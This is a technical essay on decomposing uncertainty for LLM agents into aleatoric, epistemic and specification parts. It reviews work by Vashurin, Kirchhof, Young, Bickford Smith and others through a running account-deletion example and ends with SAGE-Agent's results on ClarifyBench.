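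Defenders can reply, following Sale and colleagues, that the ambiguity is irreducible only relative to the original request. That makes the label "aleatoric" consistent, but it doesn't help the agent choose a response. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 to one meaning of "old" and 0.4 to the other, and that a badly configured migration has a 40% chance of failing. Each doubt has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and both count as aleatoric, but asking the user would resolve only the first. Vashurin and colleagues criticize the standard formula for the same reason. Its single aleatoric term cannot show whether clarifying a request would reduce the risk, so they split that term in two.

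Methods also differ in which quantity they call epistemic. Mutual information is the epistemic part in the standard formula but the aleatoric part in clarification ensembling, where it measures disagreement between readings of a request rather than between models. The rule "look things up when epistemic uncertainty is high" would therefore produce different behaviour under the two methods. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words in different ways and so conflate quantities they should keep separate.

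### One model cannot disagree with itself

The other difficulty is that a deployed language model normally has one fixed set of parameters. In the standard formula, θ then has only one possible value, so learning it gives no information about Y. I(Y; θ) is therefore zero, and the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each possible meaning of the Swahili word from the introduction. With one set of parameters, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin. An agent that consulted sources only when epistemic uncertainty was high would therefore never look the word up in a dictionary.

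Clarification ensembling avoids the zero by labeling as epistemic whatever uncertainty remains once the request is clear. This creates the opposite error. If a user asks how a fair coin will land, the request needs no clarification and the model has the correct odds. Its answers still split evenly, so the method reports 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues show that this happens whenever the outcome is random given the user's intent, even for an ideal predictor. They add that clarification methods based on a single model leave out uncertainty about its parameters, which is what the standard formula treats as epistemic.

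A developer with a large enough budget could combine several different models, which would raise the epistemic term above zero. But that term would still leave out much of what an agent doesn't know. Lin and colleagues point out that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and that introspection on the model can't estimate it. Suppose ten models correctly learn that 10% of closed accounts have an unpaid invoice, but none has access to the billing system. Because they agree perfectly, the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty for the account the agent is about to delete, even though one look-up would show whether it has an unpaid invoice.

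## The view that the two-way split fails for agents that can act

An agent that can ask questions and look things up can choose to resolve some of its doubts. Some researchers conclude that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe what somebody plans to do about an uncertainty, rather than the uncertainty itself. The idea is older than language models. According to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, engineers estimating the reliability of a structure or system class an uncertainty as epistemic if they see a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory (a variant of "aleatoric") if they don't. Two engineers with different budgets could therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

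Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still thought the labels were useful because they show where more work could help. They gave more weight to another reason, that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. Suppose the agent guards against a failed migration by copying the customer records into two new databases that run the same software, and each copy has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both copies fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. But the 2% might instead reflect uncertainty about whether the software has a bug that ruins every copy. Both copies would then fail together, and the chance of that is one in fifty. An agent that kept only the 2% figure could underestimate its risk by a factor of fifty.

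The two kinds of uncertainty also mix within a single estimate. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers learn its statistics from historical data, so their model of it is also uncertain and improves as they collect more data. An agent's estimate of a migration's failure rate is similar if it comes from a few dozen past runs.

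Some chance may not depend on how anyone models it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between missing knowledge and chance as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for a die roll but not for fundamental physics, where the theory itself contains randomness. A server crash is presumably more like the die roll, but the difference has no practical effect for an agent that cannot inspect the server's memory tonight.

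### A doubt that changes its label during a conversation

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, apply the engineers' point to conversations. They write x_t for everything the user and the agent have said up to time t, and assume the right answer stays the same throughout. Is the agent's uncertainty at time t aleatoric or epistemic?

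One could hold x_t fixed, which makes the ambiguity of "old" aleatoric, as in the clarification methods. If the user then explains the word, the agent has a new, longer conversation with less aleatoric uncertainty, but the uncertainty given the original words hasn't shrunk. One could also argue that the uncertainty is epistemic, because the agent can already reduce it at time t by asking a question. Kirchhof and colleagues think the two arguments are equally good.

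They also describe a compromise from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who discussed a similar sequence of decisions in engineering. An uncertainty counts as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and as aleatoric from then on. If the agent later thinks of another question, the uncertainty "transforms" back. Suppose the user logs off at six. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to "closed" and 0.4 to "unused" before and after six, but under this rule the uncertainty changes from epistemic to aleatoric at that time. It changes back if the user leaves a telephone number.

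### Maximal or nearly minimal

Researchers also disagree about which states count as epistemically uncertain when nobody is asking questions. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. After training, it has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. An agent might be in this state when it doesn't know whether the new database accepts accented letters.

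If the two possible models are equally plausible, the entropy formula gives this learner 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum for such a question. Wimmer and colleagues instead proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks. By that standard, this learner's uncertainty must be close to zero, because only two models remain. The uncertainty is highest for a learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, yet the entropy formula gives that second learner only 0.28 bits. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how far a case lies from the training data, so they would need to know what the learner had seen before they could give an answer.

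An agent might want to know either quantity. The torn learner could settle its question with one test record, so it has the most to gain from a single observation. The learner with no idea of the rate would need many observations and might still be unsure about the next record afterward.

The definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. Suppose migrations often fail for very small and very large databases but seldom for those in between, and a developer fits a straight line to the failure rate. The line will be wrong no matter how many migrations the developer includes. Kirchhof and colleagues report that one school calls this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it as long as the model is a straight line, while another school doesn't because fitting a curve would remove it. The label matters in practice because a developer who considers the error aleatoric may never try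 a curve.

### Young's hidden bit

A defender could hope to end these disputes about words by settling on one definition. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the field's common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its common way of measuring it. Researchers define it as the part of uncertainty that goes away with enough data, and measure it with the mutual information term in the entropy formula. Young constructs a case in which the definition and the measure give opposite answers.

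The case has two regions and a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

1. All the training data come from region A. Every label there is the result of a fair coin toss, whatever the hidden bit is.
2. In region B, every label equals the hidden bit. The learner has to predict a label in region B.
3. Because the labels in region A don't depend on the hidden bit, a million of them carry no more information about it than none. The learner's best prediction stays at 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit.
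4. Anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the whole bit of uncertainty is mutual information. By the measure, all of it is epistemic.
5. More training data will never reduce it. By the definition, none of it is epistemic, so it ought to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is 0.
6. A single label from region B reveals the hidden bit and removes all the uncertainty.

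An agent could easily face a similar case. Suppose every past import into the new database contained only Latin letters, and tonight's migration includes customers with Japanese names. The agent may learn nothing from the logs of a million earlier imports about whether the database accepts Japanese script, but it would find out by importing one test record.

Young concludes that an uncertainty is not reducible or irreducible in itself. Reducibility belongs to an uncertainty together with a set of permitted plans for getting data, which Young calls an acquisition class. The part that a class can't remove is the lowest level of expected mutual information that any plan in the class could reach, so permitting more plans can lower it but never raise it. With "more of the same data" as the reference class, Young gets three kinds of uncertainty where the usual split has two:

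- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the hidden variable.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the source the learner already has. An agent unsure of the failure rate for ordinary imports could read more of the ordinary logs.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source, such as the Japanese test record.

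A noisy version of the case shows how much the source of the data matters. If labels in region B match the hidden bit 90% of the time, the uncertainty about the next label consists of 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. No amount of data from region A reduces the epistemic part, but ten observations from region B bring it below 0.01 bits. If one training example in a thousand came from region B, the data would eventually settle the question, but Young's bounds imply that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty would remain after 780 examples. In practice, the problem therefore arises whenever the relevant cases are rare compared with the amount of data, even if the regions aren't perfectly separate.

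More of the same data can even raise the epistemic term. Young shows that an observation lowers this term by the information it gives about the hidden variable minus the information it would still give to somebody who already knew the answer. If the data can't distinguish the hypotheses, the first quantity is zero, so the data either leave the term unchanged or raise it. In a version with smooth curves instead of coin tosses, the term rose by about a quarter as the training set grew from 2 points to 32. Roughly speaking, the extra points sharpened each hypothesis's predictions without showing which hypothesis was right.

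The rise also provides a test. If more data from the usual source significantly lower the epistemic term, the uncertainty can't all be of the kind that needs a new source. Young's test was right in all ten runs on each of two artificial problems, one for each kind of uncertainty. The test can't show that a new source is needed, because a flat curve might just mean that the data help slowly. It also needs a reliable measurement of the epistemic term, which is hard to get outside artificial problems.

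### Why an ensemble can agree and still not know

Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can depend on how developers trained the networks instead of on missing knowledge.

Suppose the networks are trained on many versions of the two-region problem, with the hidden bit 0 in half of them and 1 in the other half. Predicting 50% then gives the lowest average penalty. As training improves, every network converges on 50% and the disagreement disappears, although none of them has learned anything about the bit in the current problem. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy version, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, about a thousandth of the true value.

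When a network instead has more adjustable parameters than training examples, many settings fit the data perfectly. For linear models of this kind, Young derives a formula in which the spread of predictions depends on the scale of the random starting values. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data and the real uncertainty stay the same. Groups of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Real ensembles fall between these extremes, so how far their disagreement is from the real uncertainty depends on the details of training.

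For an agent, the vanishing disagreement is the more worrying case, since a rule such as "look it up when the models disagree" would never trigger a lookup. Checking the models' confidence against past results wouldn't expose the problem either, because a prediction of 50% that comes true half the time is calibrated. Young points out that correcting the probabilities later still leaves the underlying uncertainty, which only a label from region B can remove.

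### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, proposes a replacement that starts from the decision the agent has to make. Let z be the unknown fact, a an action, ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking that action when the fact is z, and p the agent's present beliefs about z. The agent's uncertainty is the expected loss of the action it thinks best:

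h(p) = minimum over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Variance and entropy are both special cases of h. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to report probabilities and the loss is the usual logarithmic penalty, h is the entropy. Someone who has specified a loss therefore doesn't need to choose a measure of uncertainty separately.

Now suppose the agent will collect m new observations by following a policy π, which determines what it asks or looks up. Its beliefs will change from p to some p′ that depends on what it sees. The expected fall in uncertainty is:

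expected reduction(π, m) = h(p) − E[h(p′)]

The average is over the data that the policy might produce. As m goes to infinity, this quantity becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty under that policy, and the average of h(p′) becomes the irreducible part.

Suppose the agent knows that "old" means closed, and that 30% of accounts like this one have an unpaid invoice. Deleting an account with an unpaid invoice has a loss of 10. Keeping an account that should have been deleted has a loss of 2, because somebody must remove it later. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from deleting and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from keeping. The best action is therefore to keep the account, and the uncertainty is 1.4.

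The accounts department has a monthly list that names 80% of the customers who owe money, and nobody else. The probability that the customer is on it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, in which case the agent should keep the account and has no loss. If the customer isn't on it, the chance of an unpaid invoice drops to 0.06/0.76, or about 7.9%. Deleting then has an expected loss of 0.79 and keeping has 1.84, so the agent should delete. The average loss after reading the list is 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.6, so the list reduces the expected loss by 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The table compares this with other sources.

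| New data | Expected loss afterwards | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| More records of closing dates, which don't predict debts | 1.4 | 0 |
| The monthly list | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The live billing system | 0 | 1.4 |

Rereading the monthly list wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, so the irreducible part of it is 0.6 for an agent that has only the list and 0 for one that can use the billing system. The uncertainty also depends on the stakes. If keeping an account had no cost, it would be 0 from the start, even though the entropy of the agent's belief about the invoice would still be 0.88 bits.

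The expected reduction is essentially the value of information, before subtracting the cost of getting the data. A single confidence score leaves this value out. Bickford Smith and colleagues add a version that works for any method of learning from data, including methods that don't follow Bayes' rule, as long as somebody specifies how the data arise and how the learner updates. They put little weight on the limit of infinite data, which is never available in practice, and recommend estimating the reduction from a specified number of observations.

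Even that estimate is difficult, because an agent can't know in advance what the billing system contains. It has to simulate possible answers from its own beliefs and guess how it would respond to each. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the standard mutual information term is such an estimate, and that it can be far from the long-run reduction in uncertainty when data are scarce. Mutual information may still be a good guide to what to learn next. In their experiments, choosing training examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by entropy, even though entropy tended to be closer to the long-run figure. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks what the model will learn about its parameters in the short run.

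A more basic weakness is that the split relies on the agent's own beliefs, which can be wrong. If an agent is wrongly certain that "old" means closed, its uncertainty about the word is zero and asking the user seems worthless. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and say that developers need to check a model against something outside it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) includes an outside check in its formula, which splits a model's expected loss into an epistemic part, an aleatoric part and a bias. The bias measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. If every model gives the migration a 2% chance of failing and the real chance is 30%, the disagreement is 0 but the bias is 0.40 bits. The agent can't calculate the bias without knowing the real chance.

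The agent may also not have considered the right possibility. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables and categories in an analysis are adequate. Suppose the user means accounts on an old price plan. An agent that has considered only closed and unused accounts gives this reading no probability, so it ignores this reading when it estimates the value of asking a question, even though the user's reply could reveal it.

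### Fixing the information level

Defenders of the two-way split, such as Sale and colleagues, can accept these examples because they already define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the information available. Young's hidden bit is then irreducible for a learner confined to region A and reducible for one that can sample region B. Young replies that this concedes the main point, since reducibility now depends on how the learner gets its data. Young also doubts that practitioners take this dependence into account. Many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, which can't help in the two-region case.

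For many tasks, though, the defenders' reply is good enough. A program that classifies photographs receives one photograph and returns one label, and its designers know in advance what information it will have. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves think the two terms are still useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next, if writers define them precisely.

An agent is in a different position because it can choose how much information to gather. It would have to decide whether to ask the user about "old" before it knew which label applied, so the label can't help it decide.

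A chatbot's input is a string of text both before and after the user replies, so the reply changes the string but not the space of possible inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the example of a conversation partly for this reason. A defender of the two-way split might otherwise answer that the reply creates a new prediction problem, as adding a column to a table of data does.

It would be better to fix the level at everything the agent is permitted to find out. Uncertainty about the meaning of "old" and about the unpaid invoice is then epistemic from the start. The agent doesn't have to decide first, but a one-second look-up and a month-long audit fall into the same category. This version also doesn't show whether to consult the user or the billing system. The agent would still have to estimate how much each source would reduce its uncertainty and compare that with the time and effort required.

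Whether uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric can also depend on what counts as the predictor. Suppose two models put the chance of a failed migration at 20% and 80%. Alamri and colleagues show that if the company will use one of them but hasn't decided which, their disagreement counts as epistemic. If it will use their average as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which is conventionally called aleatoric. The disagreement can even improve the combined predictor, because the errors of varied models can offset one another. An agent therefore couldn't tell from the disagreement whether to look anything up, although a defender of the two-way split can consistently say that these are different modelling choices.

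### Choosing observations and changing the odds

The order of observations creates another difficulty. Young gives a small example, similar to encryption, with two independent random bits and a sensor that reports only whether they are the same. Suppose the billing system stores a flag for whether an invoice is unpaid, equally likely to be yes or no, and scrambles it with a random key kept in a different system. Neither the scrambled flag nor the key contains any information about the invoice by itself, but together they show whether it is unpaid.

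At the start, knowing the key wouldn't help to predict the flag, so relative to the key the uncertainty is all aleatoric. Once the agent has fetched the scrambled flag, it is exactly as unsure about the invoice as before, but knowing the key would now remove the whole bit, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. An agent that values look-ups one at a time would find both worthless and fetch neither. The formula of Bickford Smith and colleagues can avoid this mistake because it can be applied to a whole policy. The expected reduction in entropy is 0 for one look-up and 1 bit for the right pair. But the number of possible policies grows quickly with their length, and the formula doesn't specify which ones an agent should consider.

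*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme that keeps a running estimate of the agent's uncertainty. When the agent consults a user or a tool and gets evidence that is factual or fits what it has already stored, the estimate falls by the amount of information gained. After any other step, the existing uncertainty carries forward. This is closer to what an agent does than a fixed split, since it separates steps that inform the agent from steps that don't. But on a step-by-step measure, fetching the scrambled flag would presumably not count as reducing uncertainty.

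Neither scheme deals much with actions that change the odds. In the formulas of Bickford Smith and colleagues, new data change the agent's beliefs about z but not z itself. Suppose a failed migration has a loss of 100 and happens 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 2, and no look-up would help to predict it. If the agent moves the records in small batches, the chance of failure falls to 0.2% and the extra work has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, almost two thirds lower, although the agent has learned nothing about tonight's run. An agent should therefore sometimes do something about an uncertainty even if it counts as irreducible on every definition in terms of data.

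The formula can cover this if the probabilities of z depend on the action, but the agent then has to model what its actions cause as well as what its observations reveal. The two can be hard to separate. A rehearsal on the live server might show whether the migration will work, but also make it more likely to fail by slowing the server down. Deleting an account might erase its login record, so an agent that wants to know whether the customer had stopped using the account has to check the record first.

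## The view that uncertainty should be sorted by what would remove it

If labels such as "aleatoric" depend on what an agent plans to do, one could name each part of the uncertainty after the step that would reduce it. Vashurin and colleagues come close to this. They compare the uncertainty at two levels of information, before and after the user clarifies the request, and the difference is the part that a question would remove. The three terms in their decomposition correspond to asking the user, improving the model, and declining to predict.

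### From two terms to three

The calculation involves a request x, the user's intent z and an outcome Y that the model has to predict. The intent is a fully specified version of the request. For example, the intent behind "delete the old accounts" could be "delete the accounts that customers have closed". The agent sees only x, and several intents may fit it, each with some probability.

Vashurin and colleagues make three assumptions. First, a clarification must not change the list of possible outcomes, since otherwise nobody could compare the risks before and after it. Second, once somebody knows the intent, the original wording must carry no further information about the outcome. Third, the loss must be a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic penalty behind entropy, so that a predictor does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

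The derivation has four steps:

1. Write p for the true probabilities of the outcome given the request, and q for the model's prediction. The risk is the expected loss of q when outcomes follow p.
2. The best prediction from the request alone is p itself, so the expected loss of p is the Bayes risk. The rest is the model's excess risk, which is the epistemic term.
3. Now imagine that the user reveals the intent before the model predicts. For each intent z, the best prediction is p_z, the true probabilities given that intent, and it has a Bayes risk of its own. The average of these risks over all the intents is the residual aleatoric term.
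4. Subtract that average from the Bayes risk in step 2. The difference is specification uncertainty. It can't be negative, because p is an average of the p_z, and averaging predictions never makes them less uncertain.

The result is:

risk = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic

With the logarithmic penalty, the three terms are:

E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z ‖ p)] + KL(p ‖ q)

Here E is the average over intents and H is entropy. KL(a ‖ b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for predicting b when the true probabilities are a. If the request leaves no doubt about the intent, p_z equals p and the middle term is zero, leaving only the usual two terms.

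### An example in bits

Suppose the agent must predict whether the deletion will finish before the migration starts at midnight. Deleting the few closed accounts would finish in time with probability 0.9, but deleting the many unused accounts would finish in time with probability only 0.1. The remaining uncertainty in each case comes from how busy the server is. The two meanings of "old" are equally likely, so the true probability given the request is 0.5. The model's estimate is 0.8, which is too high.

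| Term | Calculation | Bits | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | Entropy of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.469 | Neither an answer nor a better model |
| Specification | 1 − 0.469 | 0.531 | The user's answer |
| Epistemic | 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.2) | 0.322 | A better model |
| Total | | 1.322 | |

Vashurin and colleagues say that the only way to avoid the risk from the first term is not to predict. That is reasonable for a classifier, but an agent could also change the odds by starting the deletion earlier.

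The best possible predictor would gain 0.531 bits from the user's answer, but a real model might gain more or less. If the model kept predicting 0.8 whatever the user replied, its average loss would stay at 1.322 bits and asking would have gained nothing. If it switched to the right odds for each meaning, its loss would fall to 0.469 bits. That reduction of 0.853 bits is larger than 0.531 because the answer would also have corrected the model's overestimate. Specification uncertainty is a property of the request, so an agent also needs to know how well its model handles clear requests.

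The three terms also have no obvious place for a fact that the agent could look up. In the introduction's example of the account closed last month, the user's explanation of "old" would remove 0.32 bits of uncertainty and the login record the other 0.40. If the intent includes only what the user means, the 0.40 bits from the login record count as residual aleatoric uncertainty, and the recommended response would be to abstain, although the agent only has to read the record. One could add a fourth term by repeating step 3 with the login record in place of the user, but one would then need a term for each source the agent might consult, and the sizes of these terms could depend on the order in which it consulted them.

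### What remains after clarification

In the deletion example, even a perfect predictor would have 0.469 bits of uncertainty left after clarification. Clarification ensembling would label this uncertainty epistemic, and someone who trusted the label would try to improve a predictor that is already perfect. Vashurin and colleagues show that this older method's formula is a special case of their own, with a single fixed model, so they object only to its labels. They accept those labels when the intent fully determines the outcome, because a perfect predictor then has no uncertainty left once the request is clear.

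Vashurin and colleagues also consider a defence of the older labels, which says that only the uncertainty left after clarification could reflect the model's ignorance, because the standard epistemic term is always zero for a single fixed model. They reply that the zero doesn't mean the model has no epistemic uncertainty, and that a developer could estimate it another way, for instance by training a second model to predict the first one's excess risk.

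This reply is right about the definitions, but the defence is partly right about measurement. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so any estimate has to use a model's own predictions instead. For the model that alternated between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio, the estimate is 1 bit once the question is clearly about players, although the true residual uncertainty is zero because the question has a definite answer. The new label is therefore wrong for a baseball record that the model can't reliably reproduce, just as the older one is wrong for a coin toss. The estimate alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty left after clarification comes from chance or missing knowledge.

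### Estimating the three terms

Records of past requests and outcomes can't separate the first two terms. If half of all requests with a certain wording lead to one outcome and half to the other, the wording may be clear and the outcome a matter of chance, or the wording may have two meanings, each with a certain outcome. Telling these apart takes outside information about what people might have meant. Vashurin and colleagues get it from a large language model, in four steps:

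1. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes five possible clarifications of each question.
2. Several other models each give ten answers to each clarified version. With five models, that makes 250 answers to one question.
3. Every model then assigns a probability to every answer in the pool under every clarification, including answers that only another model gave. The method groups answers with the same meaning.
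4. The average entropy for one model and one clarification is the residual term. The rise in entropy from pooling a model's clarifications is the specification term, and the further rise from pooling the models is the epistemic term.

The specification and epistemic terms depend on whether clarifications or models are pooled first. For example, one model might give a 0.9 probability that the deletion finishes in time if "old" means closed accounts and 0.1 if it means unused ones, while another gives the reverse. Pooling each model's clarifications first gives 0.5 for both models, so the specification term is 0.531 bits and the epistemic term is zero, even though the models' predictions conflict on both readings. Pooling the models first gives 0.5 for both readings, so the specification term is zero. An appendix to the paper sets out both versions, and the main experiments use the first because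 it matches the standard entropy formula. The second is the better guide here for an agent that will act on the pooled prediction, because the user's answer would leave that prediction at 0.5.

### Tests on questions with something missing

The text experiments used CoQAR-U and AmbigQA. Each question in CoQAR-U comes with a short passage, which the researchers damaged by deleting every sentence with evidence for the answer. AmbigQA has no passages, so the model must answer from memory, and 1,141 of its 1,971 questions have more than one interpretation. The researchers tested two groups of fine-tuned Gemma models, where the models in each group differed only in the order of their training examples, and one group of four unrelated models. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three groups for detecting questions that had damaged passages or were ambiguous.

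| Score | CoQAR-U | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Total of the three | 0.66–0.76 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Ordinary total, without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |

The specification term does much better than every other score on AmbigQA, but on CoQAR-U the ordinary total comes close. With the four unrelated models, the two scores were 0.787 and 0.780, a difference that hardly justifies the extra work of writing clarifications.

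The two collections also test different things. In CoQAR-U, the meaning of the question is fixed, but a fact from the story is missing. GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore instructed to propose missing facts, not new interpretations. A high score on CoQAR-U shows that the input lacks something, but an agent would still have to work out whether the user or a database could supply it. AmbigQA is closer to the ambiguity of "old", and the score is less accurate on it.

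As with clarification ensembling, the results also depend on the model that writes the clarifications. For AmbigQA, Vashurin and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to look for ambiguities and to return the question unchanged if it found none. Five unchanged questions would give a specification term of about zero, so the score partly reflects whether GPT-5.6 Luna classified the question as ambiguous. A useful comparison would be to ask GPT-5.6 Luna directly whether the question is ambiguous. Vashurin and colleagues reply that any method of separating the terms needs some model of the possible intents, and that the specification term was the best detector with every generator they tried. One generator was an image model that filled in hidden parts of pictures from a fixed prompt, without any language model.

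Generated clarifications are a poor substitute for real ones. Accuracy on CoQAR-U was 87–92% with the full passage and 31–36% with the damaged one. Averaging over five guesses at the missing facts raised accuracy on the damaged passage only to 46–47%. On AmbigQA, the clarifications helped the smaller Gemma group by about ten percentage points on ambiguous questions, but just as much on questions that were already clear. Some of the improvement presumably came from GPT-5.6 Luna adding facts that the smaller models lacked.

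An agent that only has to decide when to ask can use a single model instead of the group. When each of the four unrelated models was used alone, the specification term had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on CoQAR-U and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA. Using one model removes the epistemic term, but it also reduces the number of answers to fifty per question.

Vashurin and colleagues then tested whether the residual term predicts wrong answers to questions with nothing missing. It predicted them better than the other two terms in five of six comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81. The ordinary total, without clarifications, beat the residual term in all six, at 0.75 to 0.84. These questions mostly have definite answers, so the residual term's success probably means that it measures ignorance as well as chance.

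The pattern for specification uncertainty also appeared with pictures and sound. When a grey square covered 10% or 30% of a photograph, the specification term identified the more heavily covered version with an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.55 or less for the other terms and their total. In another test, models had to name the composer of a ten-second piano recording with a silent gap, and the specification term distinguished a three-second gap from a one-second gap with an AUROC of 0.97. Nobody's intent is in doubt in a piano recording, so these tests again concern missing information in general.

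### The epistemic term

The epistemic term is harder to test on language models. The usual test is whether it rises for inputs unlike the training data, but companies often don't disclose that data, and there is so much of it that it is unclear which inputs would be unfamiliar. Vashurin and colleagues therefore tested the term on smaller networks they trained themselves.

For pictures, they trained 20 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared its images with ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renderings of similar objects. With small and medium grey masks, the epistemic term detected the renderings with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81, but the residual term did equally well. The two terms differed clearly only with the largest masks, 0.64 against 0.46. The researchers point out that separately trained networks don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which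 is consistent with Young's proof that disagreement can vanish while the uncertainty remains. For music, the epistemic term distinguished recordings in a new collection from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.80, while the residual term was no better than guessing.

The unpaid invoice differs from both tests. The agent needs to read one record, whereas a classifier that has never seen a sculpture of a rabbit needs more training. The epistemic term covers what is wrong with the model given its input. Of the four reasons to stop, the three-term split therefore covers unclear instructions and chance, but only part of missing knowledge. It leaves out high stakes under certainty. When the agent knows that the user means closed accounts and that the deletion will succeed, all three terms are zero. They would stay at zero even if the developer chose a loss that penalised some errors more than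 others, because a certain outcome leaves no error to penalise.

### Uncertainty about a tool's settings

An agent often has to turn a request into a tool call by filling in the tool's parameters. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty over those parameters instead of over possible answers in words. Their method, SAGE-Agent, uses the list of values that each parameter can take.

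In one example, a user asks an agent to "call Alex from work". The phone has two contacts named Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask. Another user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. An agent that chooses the default number without asking could text the wrong one. Both requests might be ambiguous, and the agent can tell which one is by checking the contact list.

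The agent starts with a set of candidate tool calls and gives each a degree of belief. A parameter with a known value counts as 1. An unknown parameter with n possible values counts as 1/n, and one with unlimited values, such as free text, counts as 0.0001. The belief in a call is the product of these numbers, rescaled so that the beliefs in all the candidates add up to 1.

For each possible question, the agent then calculates how much the answer would raise its chance of making the right call:

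value of question = sum over answers of the best candidate's belief − best candidate's belief now

The agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each earlier question about the same parameter. It stops asking when it is certain enough of one candidate, when it has used up its allowance of questions, or when the best question scores less than a tenth of its belief in the leading candidate.

Suppose the user has explained that "old" means unused, but not for how long. The deletion tool takes a number of years from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no setting for keeping a backup. The agent assigns a belief of 0.05 to each of the 20 possible calls. A question about the years has ten possible answers, and the best call consistent with each answer has a belief of 0.05, so the question is worth 10 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.45. A question about the backup is worth only 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the agent asks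 about the years first. After the user answers, two calls remain with a belief of 0.5 each. The backup question is now worth 0.5, so the agent asks that too.

This value is closely related to specification uncertainty. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the specification term of Vashurin and colleagues is the expected increase in the chance of a correct prediction from learning the intent. Suri and colleagues calculate the same kind of increase for one question at a time, which is closer to what an agent has to decide. They don't have to generate and compare hundreds of answers, because the tool's description already lists the options.

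The drawback is a crude set of beliefs in which every value of an unknown parameter is equally likely, even if almost everybody keeps a backup. The formula also penalizes only repeated questions, so it counts no burden on the user for a first question. A single question covering both the years and the backup would be worth 0.95, and the rule would always rank it above the two short ones.

### Results on ClarifyBench

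To test the method, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, in which agents use 92 tools for documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. Its ambiguous tasks include tool calls with up to three hidden parameters. GPT-4o wrote requests that omitted these parameters, and a person chose the most suitable version. In other tasks, the request is complete or impossible to carry out. A language model plays the user. It is given the intended calls and answers only what the agent asks.

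The main measure, coverage, is the share of tool calls with the right parameters. These are the results for the ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Method | Coverage | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Questions chosen by entropy of possible answers | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Basic agent with tool descriptions in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
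| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

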